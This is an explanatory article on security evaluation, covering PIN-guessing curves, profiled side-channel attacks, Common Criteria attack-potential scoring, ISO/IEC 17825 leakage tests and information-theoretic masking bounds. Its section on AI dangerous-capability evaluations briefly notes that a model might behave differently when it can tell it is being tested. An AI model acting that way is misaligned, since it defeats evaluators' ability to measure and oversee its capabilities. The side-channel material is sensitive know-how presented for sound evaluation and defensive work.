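# Worst-case bounds and minimum attacker resources in security evaluation

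## Two questions a security evaluation can answer

A security evaluation tests how well a product or system holds up against people who want to defeat it. Accredited laboratories evaluate the chips in bank cards and passports, and AI companies evaluate how much new models could help someone planning a cyberattack. No real attacker takes part, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand who the attacker is (what he knows and can access at the start), his resource budget (the limit on his time, money, data, skill, access or computation), and the success criterion (what he must achieve for the attack to count).

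A worst-case evaluation tests what an attacker can achieve when given the strongest plausible knowledge, access and resources. A minimum-effort evaluation is a search for the fewest resources an attack needs to succeed.

### One curve, two readings

Here r is an amount of resources, such as a number of guesses, and p(r) is the highest probability of success that any attack, including one nobody has thought of yet, can achieve with resources r. This probability never decreases as r grows, because an attacker can always leave some resources unused.

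The worst-case question is the value of p(R) at a stated budget R, which can be three guesses, a year of laboratory time, or unlimited. For the minimum-effort question the evaluator picks a success probability d that would be worrying and looks for

r*(d) = the smallest r for which p(r) ≥ d.

Both p(R) and r*(d) can be read from the same curve, p(R) by going up from R on the horizontal axis and r*(d) by going across from d on the vertical axis. Thus r*(d) ≤ R exactly when p(R) ≥ d. Someone who had the whole curve would not need to run two kinds of evaluation.

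"Smallest" is simple only when there is one kind of resource. If one attack is faster but more expensive than another, neither is smaller. Evaluators either hold all but one quantity fixed or convert them all into a single price or score, as laboratories do under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards.

### A four-digit PIN

Suppose a bank issues PINs at random, so that all 10,000 codes are equally likely, and a stolen card locks after three wrong tries. The thief's resource is the number of tries, r. Every order of guessing works equally well, so his chance of success is p(r) = r/10,000. He has a 0.03% chance with three tries and would need 5,000 tries for a 50% chance.

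If the attacker sees one digit and its position over the owner's shoulder, 1,000 candidates remain. Three tries then give a 0.3% chance of success, and 500 tries give an even chance. (If he knows only that at least one digit is a 7, 3,439 candidates remain.) The leak multiplies the chance of success in three tries by ten and divides the number of tries needed for an even chance by ten.

The curve changes shape when people choose their own PINs. Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson estimated by how much in *A birthday present every eleven wallets*. They use both readings, calling p the marginal success rate and r* the marginal guesswork. Since no collection of real bank PINs was public, they asked bank customers how they had picked theirs, got usable answers from 805, and filled in detail from a large set of phone unlock codes. They estimate that a thief does best by trying 1234 first, then the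 years from 1990 back to 1986. The table compares their estimates with the figures for a random PIN, and the last column converts their figures from bits into tries.

| PIN, and what the thief knows | 3 tries | 6 tries | Tries for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03% | 0.06% | 5,000 |
| Random, one digit and its position known | 0.3% | 0.6% | 500 |
| Customer's choice | 1.44% | 1.94% | about 3,000 |
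| Customer's choice, birth date known | 5.52% | 8.23% | about 2,900 |
| Customer's choice, 100 popular PINs barred | 0.12% | 0.24% | about 3,500 |
| Customer's choice, 100 popular PINs barred, birth date known | 5.11% | 5.63% | about 3,400 |

Letting customers choose their PINs multiplies a thief's chance of success in three tries by 48, but lowers the effort needed for an even chance by only 40%. Almost 64% of the customers had PINs that were random or as good as random, many of them the ones the bank had sent, so a thief who has tried the popular codes still has to work through the rest. Knowing the customer's birth date helps a great deal in the first few tries but hardly at all after a few thousand. A thief will often know it, because nearly everyone carries a document showing it in the same wallet as the card.

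Whether a PIN chosen by the customer is weaker than a random PIN with one digit exposed depends on which question the evaluator asks. A thief with three tries is almost five times as likely to guess the customer's PIN, but to have an even chance of success he needs about six times as many tries against it as against the random one.

*This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (Markert, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) found a similar split in 1,220 PINs that study participants chose for unlocking a phone. Ten guesses, the most an iPhone then allowed, were enough to find 4.6% of the four-digit PINs and 6.5% of the six-digit ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the study found no sign that two more digits helped. With no limit on guesses, the same method needed 1,330 guesses to find half of the four-digit PINs and 39,389 to find half of the six-digit ones.

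### What each kind of evidence proves

An evaluator can calculate the whole curve for the random PIN, but nobody knows the best attack on most real products, so each piece of evidence bounds the curve only from above or from below.

Suppose a demonstrated attack, meaning one that somebody carried out, uses resources c and succeeds with probability q. Then p(c) is at least q and r*(q) is at most c. A better attack might succeed more often with the same resources, or equally often with fewer. A proven bound is a limit that holds for every attack within stated assumptions. If no attack using resources of at most c can succeed with probability above b, then p(c) is at most b, and any attack with a higher probability of success needs more than c. A failed attack changes neither limit, because it shows only that one method did not work, and another might work every time.

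How far can a demonstrated attack lie below the best one at the same price? For ABC's *Almost one in 10 people use the same four-digit PIN* (2025), journalists at the Australian broadcaster counted 29 million leaked codes and found 1234 at 9.0%, 1111 at 1.6% and 0000 at 1.1%. A thief who tries those three is right 11.7% of the time. A thief who counts upwards from 0000 is right little more than 1% of the time, for the same three tries. An evaluator who had thought only of counting would have reported a perfectly valid lower limit, and one about ten times too low. (The data probably contain duplicates, and codes from leaked passwords may well be sloppier than bank PINs, so 11.7% is no estimate for stolen cards.)

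Markert and colleagues measured this gap for their own participants. Their simulated thief guessed PINs in order of their popularity in an older collection of phone codes, which produced the 4.6% success rate in ten guesses. A thief who knew exactly how common each PIN was among the participants would have reached 7.86%. Part of that difference comes from the sample size, though. The 7.86% was calculated from 369 PINs at a time, and this thief's ten guesses would match 2.7% of 369 PINs even if no two people had picked the same one.

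Bounds have a different weakness, which is that they hold only if their assumptions do. The 0.03% bound covers every way of guessing a random PIN, provided the card stops after three wrong guesses. Bonneau and colleagues point out that cards keep separate counters for cash machines and for payments, so a thief with a hand-held card reader and access to a cash machine typically gets six guesses, which doubles the bound. The problem is worse for phones, because some commercial tools exploit flaws in a device to bypass its guess limit altogether.

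When the best attack is unknown, the two questions require different work. The worst-case evaluator uses resources freely to raise the demonstrated success rate towards p(R). The minimum-effort evaluator starts with an attack that works and reduces the resources it needs towards r*(d). Neither can tell from demonstrations alone how close they are to the true value, and stopping early makes the product look more secure than it is, because the success rate comes out too low or the minimum too high. A good answer to one question can also be nearly useless for the other. Given 10,000 tries, the thief who counts from 0000 and the thief with the list of popular codes both get in every time, but this doesn't show how few tries would have been enough.

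### Side-channel attacks and profiling

A chip draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the data it is handling. In a side-channel attack, the attacker records such physical signals and uses them to recover a secret, usually an encryption key. A trace is one recording of one run of the device. The most powerful version of the attack begins with profiling. The attacker obtains a copy of the device whose key he knows or can set, records many traces, and fits a statistical model, now often a neural network, of how the signal varies with the secret data. He then records traces from the real target and uses the model to score candidates for the key, one small piece at a time. A key for the common cipher AES-128 has 16 bytes, so he can rank 256 candidates for each byte instead of searching all 2^128 keys. The guessing entropy is the average position of the correct candidate in that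 ranking over repeated experiments. For a single byte, 1 means that the correct value always ranks first, and about 128 means that the attacker has learned nothing. He does not need to reach 1, because he can try the top candidates in turn.

The attacker's resources here are the profiling traces from the copy, the traces from the target, and the work of tuning the model. In *Profiled Side-Channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework*, Picek, Heuser and colleagues (2022) object to leaving these resources unlimited. An attacker with enough traces can make up for a poor model. An attacker with no limits at all "can always find the optimal attack", perhaps from a single trace, in which case a designer could do nothing. In their Efficient Attacker Framework, the evaluator instead looks for the fewest profiling traces and tuning experiments that still suffice for an attack.

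As with PINs, failed attempts are weak evidence of security. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, by Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, describes an encryption program from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, with built-in protections. Preliminary tests found no sign of leakage in up to 100,000 traces. Two researchers later used fewer than 2,000 traces to narrow the key down to about four billion candidates, which a computer can search. They had the source code and, while profiling, the random numbers on which the protections depend, so they were simulating a stronger attacker than the first testers had. The preliminary tests gave no bound on what such an attacker could do.

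### Dangerous-capability evaluations and elicitation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help with, seriously harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer system. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Evaluators usually count a model's inference compute, the computation it uses while working on a task, in tokens. A model given only a bare question may refuse, or may do badly at a task it could manage under better conditions. Elicitation means creating those conditions. The evaluator rewrites the prompts, trains the model further on similar tasks, gives it more tokens or more attempts, or builds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again.

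A new scaffold can greatly improve a model's results. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They conclude that such evaluations can set a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be.

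Failing to elicit a capability doesn't prove that a model lacks it, but it can shift the odds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that this requires a positive control, in which the evaluator runs the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and measures how often it succeeds. Suppose the procedure succeeds with 95% of capable models and never gives a false alarm. A failure then cuts the odds that the new model is capable by a factor of 20. If the procedure succeeds with only 10% of capable models, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only about 1.1. The control also makes the procedure look more reliable than it is if the new model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

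### Playing an attacker nobody has met

An evaluator testing a chip or a language model stands in for an attacker whose skill and budget are unknown. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed search for dangerous capabilities is reassuring about misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding them. They think this is likely for amateurs but doubtful for states, whose abilities are classified. Evaluators can gain a margin over attackers by using access that attackers should lack. For chips, this includes source code and the option of switching protections off; for AI models, it includes versions without safety training and the freedom to train them further. Evaluators lose this margin if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them.

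The budget is even harder to pin down. Under one company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat scenarios. The reviewers gave the framework 75% on this point and asked for more detail on what those resources are assumed to be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that evaluators match elicitation effort to a stated level of attacker skill and register the match before testing, which at least lets other people see the guess and argue with it. It is still a guess, and it can go out of date because an attacker can start work long after the evaluator has finished. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives the example of a model that later gains abilities by using newer models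 as tools, which no budget fixed on the day of the test would cover.

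## How hardware certification sets the attacker's budget

Chip evaluators also have to guess what resources an attacker will use, but certification rules determine much of the answer. Two schemes dominate. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory attacks the product and scores how demanding each successful attack is. Under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the devices or programs that handle a system's encryption), the laboratory records a fixed number of traces and checks them for leakage. Both schemes require the laboratory to be accredited, and a government agency oversees the process.

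### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The manufacturer first writes down what the product protects, against which threats, and how. It also chooses an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7. Azouaoui and colleagues stress that a higher level means more rigorous checking of the manufacturer's claims, not necessarily a more secure product. The vulnerability assessment, AVA_VAN, matters most for practical security and has five levels of its own. Levels 1 and 2 require resistance to attackers with basic attack potential, though at level 2 the evaluator searches more thoroughly for vulnerabilities. Level 3 raises the attack potential to enhanced-basic, level 4 to moderate and level 5 to high. *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for the tamper-resistant chips in ID and payment cards, uses levels 4 and 5.

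The laboratory then studies the design, looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. For smart cards, it works from a confidential catalogue of attacks maintained by a group of chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certification bodies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the scoring rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The rules allow about three person-months to test a new chip at level 5, and one to three for a product built on a chip that already has a certificate. A laboratory can deviate from these figures if it gives reasons.

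A successful attack earns points on six factors. Elapsed time runs from under an hour to over four months, and expertise from layman to a team of experts in different fields. Points for knowledge of the target depend on how closely the developer guards the information the attack needs, and points for access depend on how many copies of the product the attacker needs. Equipment is classed largely by purchase price, as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. Open samples are special copies from the developer, such as cards on which the laboratory can switch off protections or set the key. The laboratory uses them to save time, and the points reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain one.

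The laboratory scores every factor except open samples twice, once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification covers devising the attack, showing that it succeeds, and producing a script, which is a step-by-step recipe. Exploitation covers the work of a different attacker who follows the script against another copy of the product. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two phases. The smart card community separates them because buyers want to know what resources an attack will require once the script is on the internet.

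### Scoring an invented attack

Suppose a laboratory finds a profiled side-channel attack on a payment card. An expert who has cards with known keys needs three weeks to build a model of the leakage. With the model and a script, a competent technician can extract the key from a stolen card in two days. The table scores this attack under version 2 of the rules, which ENISA (2025) lists as applicable, and shows the most points each factor can normally earn.

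| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 of 6 | Two days | 4 of 10 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 of 7 | Proficient | 2 of 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Documents under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 of 9 | Nothing beyond the script | 0 of 5 |
| Access | Fewer than ten cards | 0 of 3 | One card | 0 of 6 |
| Equipment | Specialised measuring station | 3 of 7 | The same | 4 of 8 |
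| Open samples | Closely controlled cards with known keys | 5 of 9 | Not allowed | – |
| Total | | 18 | | 10 |

The two phases add up to 28 points. The next table shows what the lowest-scoring attack on a product means for its certificate.

| Lowest total found | Product resists attackers with attack potential of | Highest AVA_VAN level it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 2 |
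| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

The card can therefore meet level 4 but not level 5, provided the laboratory finds no cheaper attack.

Because the first calculation assumes cards with known keys, the laboratory also calculates a total for an attacker without such cards. Suppose he would need more than a month to devise the attack and more than a month for each stolen card. His total includes no points for open samples but six more for time, which makes 29. The laboratory records the lower total, so the result stays at 28.

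An exception to this rule matters a great deal for profiling. It applies if the attack is impractical without the special samples, the samples are not public, and the developer formally declares that cards in the field lack the function in question. The laboratory must then rate the whole attack "not practical", which counts as high resistance. A profiled attack that works in the laboratory can therefore be excluded from the result. However, the developer must consider whether attackers could train their model on a "sibling product", a similar one with fewer protections that is already in use.

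### The total as a minimum-effort measure

The total combines time, skill, money and access into a single number, the r of the curve described earlier. The lowest total that the laboratory finds is an upper limit on r*, the least that an attacker needs. The attack's success probability affects the total through the access factor. An attack that works on one card in twenty takes about twenty cards, which adds one point for identification and two for exploitation.

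The certificate's wording, "resistant to attackers with high attack potential", suggests a lower limit on the attacker's effort, but the evidence is only that a competent laboratory searched for a few months and found no attack rated below 31 points. The upper limit is also less certain than it would be for an attack carried out in full, because laboratories often estimate the exploitation phase, or recover a few bytes of a key and calculate how long the rest would take.

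Points are also a crude measure of an attacker's resources. Replacing a €9,000 instrument with an €11,000 one adds four points to the total, but replacing that with a €190,000 one adds none. Picek and colleagues point out that the score for elapsed time favours attacks with little profiling effort, which their own framework is also meant to find.

Adding the two phases together also hides how the effort is divided between the attacker who develops the script and those who use it. Once the script is public, a thief in the example faces only the 10 points for exploitation. If all the cards shared one master key, the script would contain it, exploitation would score zero, and the same attack would total 18 points, two bands lower. How long an attack can take and still be worthwhile also depends on the key. In ENISA's example, the operator cancels a card's keys within days of its loss, so an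 attack that takes a week is useless. A key shared by the whole system could be worth a year's work.

### The leakage test in ISO/IEC 17825

FIPS 140-3 is designed to minimize the cost of evaluation. Azouaoui and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the scheme takes its side-channel test from the international standard ISO/IEC 17825, though NIST, the US standards agency, can modify the details. The test applies at the top two of the scheme's four security levels. For symmetric ciphers such as AES, under the 2016 edition of the standard, the laboratory only has to look for evidence that the power signal depends on the data, without recovering a key from it.

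The tester has the module encrypt one fixed message thousands of times and random messages thousands of times, all under the same key. At every point of the trace, he compares the average signal in the two groups using a t-test, which checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. He also sorts the random-message traces by the value of a bit or byte inside the cipher and compares those groups with further t-tests. He does all this twice with separate traces, and the module fails if both rounds show such a difference in the same direction at the same point.

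The resource budget depends on the security level. According to Whitnall and Oswald's *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, the standard's 2016 edition sets 10,000 traces for level 3, with at most six hours of recording per test and 72 hours overall. For level 4, it sets 100,000 traces, with at most 24 hours per test and 288 hours overall.

ISO/IEC (2024) replaced the 2016 edition in January 2024. Its final draft, ISO/IEC (2023), still had separate time limits and pass/fail conditions for levels 3 and 4. The free preview of the standard omits the annex with the trace numbers, so 10,000 and 100,000 are safe to quote only for the 2016 edition. The new edition's introduction puts the achievable assurance at low to medium and states that "level high is not reachable", because the tester sees the module only from outside. It adds that attackers with more resources can still succeed against a module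 that has passed.

### Why "no leak found" depends on the number of traces

A t-test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a leak reported where there is none, and a false negative is a real leak that the test misses. The statistical power of a test is the probability that it detects a leak of a given size. For two equally large groups of traces, Whitnall and Oswald use the standard formula

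N = 4 (z_α/2 + z_β)² / d².

N is the total number of traces in the two groups. The size of the leak, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the signal. α and β are the false positive and false negative rates, and the z values are the matching points on the normal curve. With both rates at 5%, the z values are 1.96 and 1.645, so N is about 52/d², and a leak half as large takes four times as many traces to find.

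The table applies this to a single test at one point of the trace, with a false positive rate of 5%. Most of the figures come from Whitnall and Oswald, and the rest follow from their formula.

| Size of leak (d) | Chance of detection, 10,000 traces | Chance of detection, 100,000 traces | Traces for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | About 1,300 |
| 0.04 | 52% | Almost 100% | 32,487 |
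| 0.01 | 7% | 35% | About 520,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 3.6% | About 52 million |

The figure of 0.04 comes from Whitnall and Oswald's attacks on AES running on two microcontrollers and an RFID chip. They measured the leak wherever an attack reliably recovered part of the key, because using the t-test to decide which leaks were real would have been circular. The smallest exploitable leaks on the three devices were between 0.041 and 0.062. A single test with the level 3 budget would miss a leak of 0.04 about half the time.

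But an evaluation tests many points, and one detected leak is enough to fail the module. In an example with about 30 leaking points in a trace of 1,400, the level 3 budget gives just under a 95% chance of detecting at least one leak of this size, and detection is almost certain with the level 4 budget. The mandated trace counts were therefore reasonable for devices that leak this much, but far too small for well-protected hardware. Whitnall and Oswald cite researchers who used up to 500 million traces to break chips protected by masking, which hides the data behind random numbers. They propose 0.001 as a leak size that evaluators should care about. At that size, the chance of detection is 2.8%, hardly better than the 2.5% chance that noise alone produces a difference in the same direction.

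The test compares only averages, under one key, so more traces do not help it detect other kinds of leaks. Masked devices, for example, can leak through the spread of the signal or through combinations of points. The ANSSI program described earlier, which uses masking, passed a test of this type before an attack broke it.

The 2016 rules also produce false alarms. They allow a 5% false-alarm rate at each point, so a module that leaks nothing is more likely than not to fail once the trace is 600 points long, even though both rounds have to agree. The original test used a rate of about 0.001%, which almost eliminates the problem. But if an evaluator also wants the chance of missing a leak to be that low, the smallest leak the test can reliably find is more than twice as large as when both rates are 5%.

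A leakage test therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on an attacker's success, because a detected leak may be useless for recovering the key and an undetected one may be enough. Limiting every attack requires a bound on how much information the traces carry, which a t-test does not supply. An evaluator can still make a pass more informative by reporting how large a leak the test could have missed. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) reports that t-tests of this type still dominate practice, but it also describes a method by Bache and colleagues that uses confidence intervals to put an upper limit on specified leaks, under stated statistical assumptions.

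### The argument over fixed budgets

Without an agreed budget, a product's result would depend on how long its laboratory decided to keep testing, and manufacturers would have a reason to choose the laboratory that stops soonest. ENISA gives its person-month figures to harmonise evaluations. It also tells laboratories that do no leakage assessment to cap the recording time or the number of traces beforehand, so that results stay comparable. ISO/IEC describe their test as a "push-button" approach with moderate costs, which independent testers can reproduce with similar results. The alternative of testing against the best attacker one would meet in practice is hard to specify, because people disagree about what is practical and the answer changes over time.

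ISO/IEC also argue that beyond a certain number of traces, assurance hardly increases. This is plausible when a test misses leaks because it doesn't look for them. It is much less plausible for small leaks, where increasing the number of traces from 100,000 to 52 million raises the chance of detection from 3.6% to 95%.

The designers of the points system wanted to reduce subjectivity, but the developer, the laboratory and the certification body still arrive at the score through discussion, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree. In the invented example, if the documents that the attacker needs counted as "critical" instead of "restricted", the card would gain four points, and its total of 32 would meet level 5. The developer could earn those points by guarding the documents more closely, without changing the chip. This would make the attack harder, but only until somebody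 leaked the documents.

Outsiders also cannot check whether a laboratory has tried the right attacks, because the detailed catalogue is confidential. One reason for secrecy is that publishing the details would help attackers as well as buyers. ENISA publishes an outline of attacks, from cutting into the chip to disturbing it with a laser, and says that the list is not exhaustive. Whitnall and Oswald consider testing against such a catalogue unsustainable even for the laboratories, since the number of attacks keeps growing and it is hard to tell in advance which ones matter for a given product.

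Attacks get easier after the certificate is issued, however thorough the laboratory's work was. ENISA's rules allow for more computing power, cheaper tools and new ones, and they already class a high-end graphics card as standard equipment. If the price of the measuring station in the example fell below €10,000, the total would drop from 28 to 24 and the card would no longer meet level 4. The certification body also sets a date on which points for developing a new type of attack expire. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/2462, which updated the scoring documents, a certification body should withdraw the certificate of a product that fails reassessment. The cards may still stay in use for years, since issuers normally replace a generation only every three to five years.

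## Bounds on what leaked information gives any attacker

An evaluator who wants a bound on every attack has to measure how much a trace reveals about the key, regardless of how the attacker uses the trace. A leakage test does not provide such a bound.

### From bits to traces

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A randomly chosen key byte has 256 equally likely values, so its entropy is 8 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation reduces this uncertainty:

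I(K; X) = H(K) − H(K | X).

H(K) is the entropy of the key byte K before the attacker sees the trace X, and H(K | X) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. The mutual information is zero if the trace has nothing to do with the key, and 8 bits if one trace always gives the byte away. A noisy chip usually leaks a small fraction of a bit per trace. (The attacker is assumed to know the text being encrypted, so the evaluator calculates all these quantities with the text given.)

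An attacker calculates a guess at the key from the traces, and no calculation can add information about the key that the traces did not contain. A guess that is usually right therefore requires traces that contain a lot of information about the key. *Best Information is Most Successful* (de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, 2019) uses this to derive a minimum number of traces that an attacker needs.

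Fano's inequality makes this exact. Suppose the guess is right with probability p, and someone who knows the key wants to tell the attacker what it is. Saying whether the guess is right takes h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. If the guess is wrong, picking out one of the other 255 values takes at most log₂ 255 bits more. The uncertainty that remains after the guess is thus at most h(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 255. If the noise in each trace is also independent of the noise in the others, q traces carry at most q times the information in one. Writing I for the information per trace,

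q ≥ f(p) / I, where f(p) = 8 − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 255.

For a 90% chance of success, h(p) is 0.47 and the last term is 0.80, so f(p) is about 6.73 bits. If each trace carries 0.01 bit, no attack can reach 90% with fewer than 673 traces.

| Chance that the first guess is right | f(p) in bits | Minimum traces at 0.01 bit each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 (blind guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 34 |
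| 50% | 3.00 | 300 |
| 90% | 6.73 | 673 |
| 99% | 7.84 | 784 |

The same table shows that an attacker with 300 traces has at most about a 50% chance of success. It also shows that a chip must leak less than about 0.00007 bit per trace to keep that chance below 90% for an attacker with 100,000 traces, the level 4 trace budget in the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825.

An evaluator can put an upper bound on I without knowing exactly how the chip leaks. If the noise follows a normal distribution and adds to the signal, I is at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR). Here SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the data-dependent part of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. An SNR of 0.014 gives the 0.01 bit in the example.

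### How close the bound comes to a real attack

De Chérisey and colleagues tried their method on public traces from a board running DES, an older cipher. An attacker can recover its key in eight pieces of 6 bits. For the piece that leaked least, the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.064 at the best point of the trace, which gives a minimum of 131 traces for 99% success. A simple attack, which correlates the measured signal with the signal predicted for each candidate, needed about 300. If the noise assumption holds, the best attack on that point needs between 131 and about 300 traces. The minimum doesn't apply to an attacker who combines several points, because they can collect more information per trace.

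De Chérisey and colleagues themselves give a minimum of 243 for this piece, which is closer to the attack's figure. They got it by fitting a curve to simulated data, so it may be a good prediction, but it is not a proven bound.

Part of the gap arises because later traces largely repeat information from earlier ones, but the bound counts the information from every trace as new. The total can never exceed the entropy of the key, whereas q × I grows without limit. The bound is therefore most accurate for small numbers of traces. A second inequality in the same work levels off at 8 bits and is more accurate when the success rate is close to 100%.

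### Masking

Masking is a well-established defence against side-channel attacks. The chip splits each secret value into d random shares. With two shares, it picks a random byte r and works with r and y ⊕ r instead of the secret byte y. (The symbol ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ.) Either share alone is a random byte that reveals nothing about y, and the chip draws new shares for every run, so the attacker has to learn something about all the shares in the same run.

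Suppose that each share leaks completely in 1% of runs and not at all in the others. An attacker sees an unmasked value in one run in 100, both shares of a two-share value in one run in 10,000, and all shares of a three-share value in one run in a million. For a 90% chance of seeing the value at least once, the attacker needs about 230 traces if it is unmasked, 23,000 if it has two shares, and 2.3 million if it has three. Each additional share multiplies the number of traces by 100, while the chip's computation grows far more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of shares for the usual way of multiplying masked values.

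Real shares leak a little in every run instead of everything in a few. Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete* (2015), deal with this by replacing the real leak with an all-or-nothing leak that is at least as useful to the attacker. If each share leaks at most I bits per trace, it is enough to let each share leak completely with probability ε = N√(I/2), where N is the number of values a share can take. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the attacker's chance of recovering the secret from m traces is then at most

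1 − (1 − ε^d)^m.

The replacement greatly overestimates the attacker. For a byte, N is 256, so ε reaches 1 and the bound becomes useless once a share leaks about 0.00003 bit per trace. Even at lower leakage, the bound can be extremely loose. De Chérisey and colleagues give the example of an unmasked byte with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.00001. The formula gives a minimum of 4 traces for 90% success, but the best possible attack needed about 1.5 million in simulation. Fano's inequality gives a minimum of about 930,000 traces.

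Duc and colleagues suspected that the factor N and the square root came from the method of proof rather than from anything an attacker could exploit. They conjectured that, with enough noise, ε could be replaced by I. The table shows what this would mean for 90% success.

| Shares | Traces if each share leaks 0.1 bit | Traces if each share leaks 0.01 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 230 |
| 2 | 230 | 23,000 |
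| 3 | 2,300 | 2.3 million |
| 4 | 23,000 | 230 million |

The constants are rough (for a single share at 0.01 bit, Fano's inequality already guarantees 673), but the growth matters more. An extra share multiplies the attacker's work by 100 on the chip that leaks less and by only 10 on the other. Masking amplifies existing noise, so it achieves very little on a chip with almost none.

Simulations support the conjecture. When the signal-to-noise ratio was below about 0.1, the information that two shares of an AES value leaked together closely matched the conjectured product of what each leaked alone. The number of traces simulated attacks needed also grew with the noise at the conjectured rate. A separate proven bound limits the leak from a whole masked multiplication to roughly 1.72d times the leak from one set of shares, and in simulations with three shares the leak came close to this limit.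 *Cumulant Expansion of Mutual Information for Quantifying Leakage of a Protected Secret* (2021) similarly derives that, under high noise, the information about a masked secret shrinks as a power of the noise variance.

Later proofs have come closer to the conjecture. *What can Information Guess?* (2024) cites two of these improvements. Masure, Rioul and Standaert presented a nearly tight proof in 2022, and a 2023 paper removed the factor N, which is the loss due to the field size.

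In *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) derived different bounds for chips with two shares. They noticed that the 2019 bound is nearly useless for these chips because it counts everything the traces reveal about the signal, including the random masks. That total grows with every trace, even though the masks are worthless to the attacker. They instead counted only information about the secret byte, which can never exceed 8 bits, and estimated it with a million simulated draws. The resulting bounds followed the success rate of the best possible attack at six noise levels.

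### What the number of shares leaves out

The masking bounds assume that the signal from each share depends on that share alone. In *Worst-case side-channel security*, Bronchain (2022) treats this independence and sufficient noise as the two things an evaluator has to check. Software can break this independence by overwriting one share with another in a register, because the power drawn then depends on the difference between them, which may be the secret. This typically halves the effective number of shares. For a chip with four shares that each leak 0.01 bit, the table's 230 million traces would fall to 23,000.

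An attacker can also exploit more than one secret value, since a masked AES computation handles many intermediate values that depend on the same key byte. In simulations, using all of them instead of one reduced the number of traces needed by a factor of about 50 with three shares and about 100 with seven. Repeated handling of the same shares can help the attacker even more. If the chip loads each of five shares five times in one run, the attacker can average out some of the noise on every share before combining them, which increases the information gained by a factor of up to 5⁵, or 3,125. An evaluator who measures the leakage of one share and extrapolates to five would miss both effects.

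### When the leakage has to be estimated

All these bounds depend on the true mutual information, but nobody knows the true distribution of a real chip's leakage. The evaluator instead has a statistical model of that distribution, built by profiling. For every trace, the model assigns a probability to each candidate key. The evaluator can calculate two quantities from the model, which differ only in where the traces come from.

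Perceived information measures how much information about the key an attacker can extract using a given model. The evaluator computes it as the entropy of the key plus the average of log₂ m over fresh traces from the real chip, where m is the probability the model gives the correct key. It never exceeds the true mutual information and equals it only if the model's probabilities are right. A bad enough model has negative perceived information, which means the attacker would do better to guess blindly.

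Hypothetical information is the same sum averaged over traces simulated from the model. It measures how much a chip would leak if it behaved exactly as modelled. Bronchain recommends it for masking bounds because it overestimates the mutual information, which gives a safe underestimate of the resources an attacker needs.

The term "overestimates" needs some care. Suppose, for example, that the secret is one bit and each trace gives the attacker a bit that matches it 60% of the time. The true mutual information is 0.029 bit. An evaluator who estimates the match rate from 100 profiling traces will often be off by about five percentage points in either direction.

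| Match rate in the model | Perceived information | Hypothetical information | Minimum traces for 90% success, from the hypothetical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 73 |
| 60% (correct) | 0.029 | 0.029 | 18 |
| 65% | 0.021 | 0.066 | 8 |

Perceived information falls below the truth whichever way the model is wrong. Hypothetical information can fall above or below it. In the first row, it leads to a false guarantee that an attacker needs at least 73 traces, when a majority vote over about 40 is right 90% of the time. The two wrong values of hypothetical information average 0.037, which is above the truth. Models built by plain counting generally overestimate on average in this way, because errors that make the leak look larger raise the result by more than equal errors in the other direction lower it. This doesn't extend to every kind of model. For example, a model that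 assumes normally distributed noise with the same spread for every key leaves out any information carried by the spread, however many traces the evaluator collects.

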